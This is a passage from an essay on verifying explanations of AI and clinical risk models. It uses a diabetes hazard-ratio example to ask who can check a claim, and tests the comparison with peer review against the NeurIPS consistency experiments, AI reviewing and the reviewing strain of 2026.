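With the biased model, the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost percentage points, which could easily be chance. They should have been most useful there, since a clinician who noticed that the heat map made no sense could have ignored the prediction. The result applies to heat maps and written cases, and a different sort of explanation might do better. But it shows that giving clinicians the basis for a recommendation doesn't mean they can review it.

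### Understanding a claim and checking it

People understand a claim about a model if they can tell what would follow from it, such as which of two patients the model would give the higher risk. To check the claim, they also need a method that could show it to be false, and access to whatever that method requires. The rejected applicant in Austria may understand that a higher income would have changed the result, but she would need to use the model to check this. An engineer with the model's weights may be able to rerun every calculation without understanding what the model does.

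Merry and colleagues expect statisticians, clinicians and patients each to get an appropriate explanation of the same model, but they add that their framework doesn't cover whether an explanation is useful. If a patient wants to use an explanation to decide on treatment, the model's maker has to show separately that the explanation is good for that purpose.

People who can't check a claim have to rely on somebody who can. This is reasonable if that person checked the claim, had access to the right model and would have reported a failure. An explanation for a patient could therefore include a sentence or two on who checked it and how, even if the patient never reads the evidence.

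### One claim, four audiences

Merry and colleagues' claim about diabetes is a good example because it is easy to understand and partly wrong. They say that in PREDICT, diabetes raises risk by 72 to 75% at the average age, roughly doubles it at age 40, and raises it by about 40% at age 70.

A statistician can check the claim using the published coefficients, without any patient data. The coefficients give women a hazard ratio of about 2.5 at age 40 and 1.3 at age 70, so the claim is wrong at both ages. If the claim were about diabetes in New Zealanders rather than the model, the statistician would also want confidence intervals and a reason to think that the study had accounted for other differences between patients.

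A doctor is unlikely to do this calculation but could test the claim on a calculator that runs the published equations. Suppose a 40-year-old woman's other risk factors give her a five-year risk of 4.0% without diabetes. With diabetes, the equations give 9.6%, which the screen would show as 10%. If Merry and colleagues' ratio of 2.04 were right, it would show 8%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even a starting risk of 4.49%, which would also show as 4%, would rise only to about 9% with that ratio. But for someone at low risk, the screen might show 1% with and without diabetes. In a New Zealand clinic, entering diabetes may also make the software switch to a separate set of equations, and then the change on the screen wouldn't measure this coefficient.

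A regulator would want to know about the software that clinics use. With unrounded outputs, an inspector can recover the hazard ratio without seeing the coefficients:

hazard ratio = log(1 − risk with diabetes) / log(1 − risk without diabetes).

This works because the model calculates 1 − risk by raising a fixed number to the power exp(η), and taking logarithms turns that power into a multiplier. For the same woman, log(0.904)/log(0.96) is 2.47. The inspector could repeat the test at several ages and for both sexes, then compare the answers with the documentation. If the inspector applied Annex IV, the file should also contain the software version, the signed test reports and the accuracy for particular groups, such as people with diabetes, for whom a correctly described model could still predict badly.

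The patient might hear that the calculator estimates that about 10 in 100 women with her results will have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years, and that the estimate would be about 4 in 100 if they didn't have diabetes. She can understand this and use it to ask better questions. She can also check whether the doctor entered her details correctly, which the other three might miss. But she can't check the equation, and she might wrongly conclude that bringing her blood sugar under control would lower her risk to 4%. The calculator compares people with and without a diagnosis, so it doesn't predict what treatment would do for her.

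| Audience | Evidence it can use | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Coefficients and the formula | That clinics run this version |
| Doctor | The same patient entered with and without diabetes | How the software handles diabetes internally |
| Regulator | Unrounded outputs, documentation and test reports | That the cases it tested are enough |
| Patient | Her own details and a plain comparison of risks | The equation, and whoever checked it |

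## Does the comparison with peer review hold?

The patient in the last example has to trust whoever checked the equation. Merry and colleagues let each audience decide which methods of checking are adequate, so an audience could settle on a bad one. They defend this by comparing it to peer review, in which experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Communities apply different standards, they write, "yet the process remains sound because standards are established and consistently applied." In full, the argument is:

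1. Different scientific communities apply different standards of evidence.
2. Each community has established its standards and applies them consistently.
3. A process that applies established standards consistently is sound.
4. So peer review is sound, even though standards differ.
5. Audiences for explanations of AI models can set standards in the same way.
6. So verification can be sound too, even though audiences differ.

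Communities clearly do have different standards, as mathematicians and safety reviewers show. Merry and colleagues offer no evidence for the rest.

### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, have twice tested whether its reviewers would make the same decision again. In 2014 the conference's chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, repeated it with more papers and didn't tell the committees about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports their results.

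| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |

If two committees each accept a share a of the papers at random, they will disagree on 2a(1 − a) of them. For 2021 this is 2·0.227·0.773, or 35.1%. The committees disagreed less often than that, but two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half, compared with about three-quarters by chance. The 2021 disagreement rate also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, against 38.7% by chance.

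Many of the disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the people who had overseen the reviews of the disputed papers, who called the paper borderline in 48% of their responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's in 7%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. These cases weaken the comparison most, because they concern the evidence and not just taste.

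Merry and colleagues could fairly object that a conference judges whether a paper is new and interesting, as well as whether its evidence is good enough. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. They suggest scoring rigour, clarity, originality and significance separately. Reviewers might agree much more often on a narrow question, such as whether an ablation has a suitable control, but neither experiment measured this.

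It may help to agree on the procedure beforehand. Hannah Bast tried this at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms and describes the results in *PART 1*, in Communications of the ACM. Two committees of 12 people followed the same detailed procedure on 51 submissions, and 58% of the papers they accepted were the same, compared with 24% by chance. Each committee accepted only about 12 papers, though, so a single paper could account for the improvement over NeurIPS. The committees agreed most about weak papers. Neither considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected, but one committee clearly accepted nine papers, and the other rejected four of them.

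Since 2021, researchers have mostly estimated consistency from public scores. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. Those figures may be too low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS papers, where the real rate was 26.6%. According to NeurIPS, its 2026 reviewing experiment tests AI assistance for reviewers rather than comparing committees again.

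*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses the scores reviewers gave before discussion. In its simulations, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. Most of the drop in the last year came from fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale.

Reviewers may also ignore a clear standard. ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, told some of its 2026 reviewers not to use language models at all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the respondents under this ban said they had used one anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true rate could be quite different.

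### Agreement and accuracy

A perfectly consistent process is reliable, in that a second attempt would give the same verdict, but both verdicts can be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would always agree, and their decisions would be worthless. Similarly, two reviewers who approve any saliency map that outlines the object in a picture will agree even when the network has random weights.

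If one committee says that a claim about a model is true and another says that it's false, one of them has made a mistake. Disagreement between committees therefore shows that the review process isn't fully accurate, but committees that agree could both be wrong.

Making reviewers agree can make decisions worse. At ICLR, reviewers often change their scores, nearly always upwards, after reading one another's reviews and the authors' reply. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated these changes without adding new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the selection got worse. Before the changes, 61.3% of the chosen papers were really among the best 32%, and afterwards only 57.7% were. Real discussions may do better because they can bring out new information. The simulation also uses a limited definition of a paper's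 quality, which is whatever its reviewers have in common.

AI reviewers show the same problem more clearly. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than human ones. But Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, found that a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as two or three people would. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and together they missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, judged AI reviews to be better than expert human ones on every measure they could construct. Both results could be right, since adding seven more AI reviews may improve little on a single excellent one.

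Another defence of varied standards is that they may make different communities' errors more independent. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of fooling engineers and a 20% chance of fooling statisticians. If their errors are independent, the claim fools both groups only 4% of the time. If they share a blind spot, it could fool both 20% of the time. Different standards could therefore make science more accurate, but only if a claim has to satisfy more than one community. Merry and colleagues, however, require only the intended audience to accept the method.

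### Repairing the argument

A defender of the comparison could reply that scientists also criticise the standards they apply. Many interpretability researchers stopped trusting saliency maps just because they looked right after others tried the methods on random networks. Two groups explained the card-shuffling networks differently and both papers passed peer review, but a third group later ran the missing control. In both cases, researchers tested an accepted method where it should have failed, and it did not fail.

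This is a good reply, but it gives a different reason for thinking the process is sound. The third premise should say that a process is sound if a community states its standards, applies them consistently, tests them on cases with known answers, and drops those that fail. Even then, "sound" can only mean that the community tends to find and correct its mistakes, so any particular explanation it accepts may still be false.

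The comparison also assumes that audiences for explanations have such a process. Interpretability researchers have parts of one, although Lan and colleagues say that the field still has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to checking its work. Patients and rejected loan applicants have none. They don't meet to compare explanations, and most never learn which ones were wrong. They can judge whether they understand a claim and whether it answers their question, but people who can test the method should decide whether it is adequate. This fits Merry and colleagues' own separation of hypothesis and evidence.

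### Readers as evidence

Merry and colleagues also apply the comparison to their own paper, counting readers' acceptance of the PREDICT explanation as evidence for their framework. They deny that this is circular, which is reasonable because readers can reject the explanation.

A reader's acceptance is weak evidence that an explanation is correct if readers would often accept a false one too. Suppose an explanation has an even chance of being correct, and 95% of readers would accept a correct one. If 80% would also accept one with wrong numbers, a single reader's acceptance raises the chance that it is correct to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If readers repeated the calculations and only 10% accepted the wrong numbers, a single acceptance would raise the chance to 90%.

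These percentages are invented, but even official reviewers often don't check calculations. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 3, "fairly confident", included the statement "Math/other details were not carefully checked."

Acceptance also supports only half of Merry and colleagues' definition of verifiability. It shows that the audience accepts the method, but not that the method can determine whether the claim is accurate. The errors in the PREDICT explanation are better evidence that it can, because a method that exposes false claims can tell them from true ones.

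### Proposals for better standards

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication, on a public website. Researchers would post replications, criticisms, failed attempts and partial results, and others could respond or build on them at any time. Much of this already happens on forums and social media, where it is easy to lose. For example, somebody retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and reported in a forum comment that the circuit recovered much less of the effect than the original measure had suggested.

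The website would also have a page for each proposed guideline, such as a test that every circuit should pass, where people could argue about it and link to experiments. Auditors would draw their standards from these pages. Lan and colleagues answer five objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| It's enough that a method works in practice | Somebody still has to define "works" and test it under realistic conditions |
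| Standards discourage new ideas | Guidelines should be minimal, and the community should remove arbitrary ones |
| Good standards are hard to define | Guidelines can ask for representative tests and a statement of uncertainty instead of a fixed threshold |
| It is too early | Starting now would reveal disagreements before the field becomes too large to organise |
| Methods change too fast | General approaches such as patching will last, as good programming habits have |

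The last answer is the least convincing. Patching has lasted, but Miller and colleagues found that researchers do it in many different ways. A guideline general enough to last may be too general to settle a dispute. Lan and colleagues also propose using AI agents to trace and score the evidence behind claims, with people checking the results. AI reviewers can share errors, which is a good reason to keep the human check. The whole plan depends on active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet have.

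Another proposal is to grade claims. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* describes the highest of five grades, "validated (within scope)". For a claim to earn this grade, researchers must describe what every component does, confirm at least one new numerical prediction that they stated beforehand, and show where the mechanism stops working. The claim loses the grade if a prediction fails or someone finds an unexplained component within its scope.

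The rules are demanding, but the website doesn't seem to apply them strictly. It gives the top grade to Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the modular-addition network, although their formula described 79 of the 512 neurons less well than the rest. The website also counts the network's failure at multiplication as a test of where the mechanism stops working, but nobody had trained the network to multiply, so it would have failed whatever mechanism it used for addition.

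Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the results. This stops them from quietly choosing the analysis that looks best. Huang acknowledges writing the plan for the ICLR study after fitting the model, so it doesn't give the same protection. The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials from before and after 2000, when registration became a requirement. The treatment showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 earlier trials but only 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

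Lan and colleagues cite guidelines from software engineering, biology and medicine as precedents. The biology guideline, MIAME (2001), lists what researchers should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. The medical guideline, GRADE, is a system for rating how certain the evidence is. MIAME and GRADE have both had mixed results.

In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues tried to reproduce one result from each of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, a journal that required authors to follow the MIAME reporting standard. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce ten. The failures were mainly due to unavailable data, which suggests that a reporting standard needs someone to enforce it.

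GRADE seems to make experts more consistent without a matching improvement in accuracy. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues found that agreement between two raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7 when they used GRADE, where 1 is perfect agreement (*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, 2013). But Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues found that the ratings were poor at predicting which results would hold up as new studies appeared (*The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, 2016).

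Clearer criteria may not improve agreement by much in other settings. Svege, in *Why do reviewers disagree*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications in Norway. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, such as some being harsher than others, and most was specific to the application. Svege expects clearer criteria and more structured forms to help only a little.

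### Reviewing under strain in 2026

Any new standard will have to be workable for a very large number of papers. ICLR had 4,833 reviewed papers in 2023 and 40,458 in its 2027 edition. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for that edition had taken 188 working years by early November 2026. ICLR now limits each author to twenty submissions.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, is also under strain. Its moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and in October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI and complains of "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint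 server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

AI is also changing what authors mean by review. In the abstract of their paper on feature dictionaries, Tajfar and Tajfar write that "an independent blind reviewer" checked every proof. The reviewer was an AI agent, built on the same family of models as the agents that drafted the proofs. Tajfar and Tajfar disclose this on the first pages and add that no human mathematician besides themselves has verified the proofs. But someone who reads only the abstract would probably assume the reviewer was a person. The reviewing agent may also share blind spots with the agents that drafted the proofs.

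STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors, as an experiment, to show that they understand their work. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, which are public from the start and carry their names. An author also has to record a video explaining each paper. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 at previous editions.

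The video partly addresses Gamburd's worry about proofs that nobody understands. Preparing one might expose mistakes that authors miss when they edit an AI's draft. Anyone who had to explain on camera why diabetes multiplies a 40-year-old woman's hazard by 2.04 would probably have worked out the number first and found that it was 2.47. But the video doesn't replace checking, because an author can give a clear and confident account of a false result.
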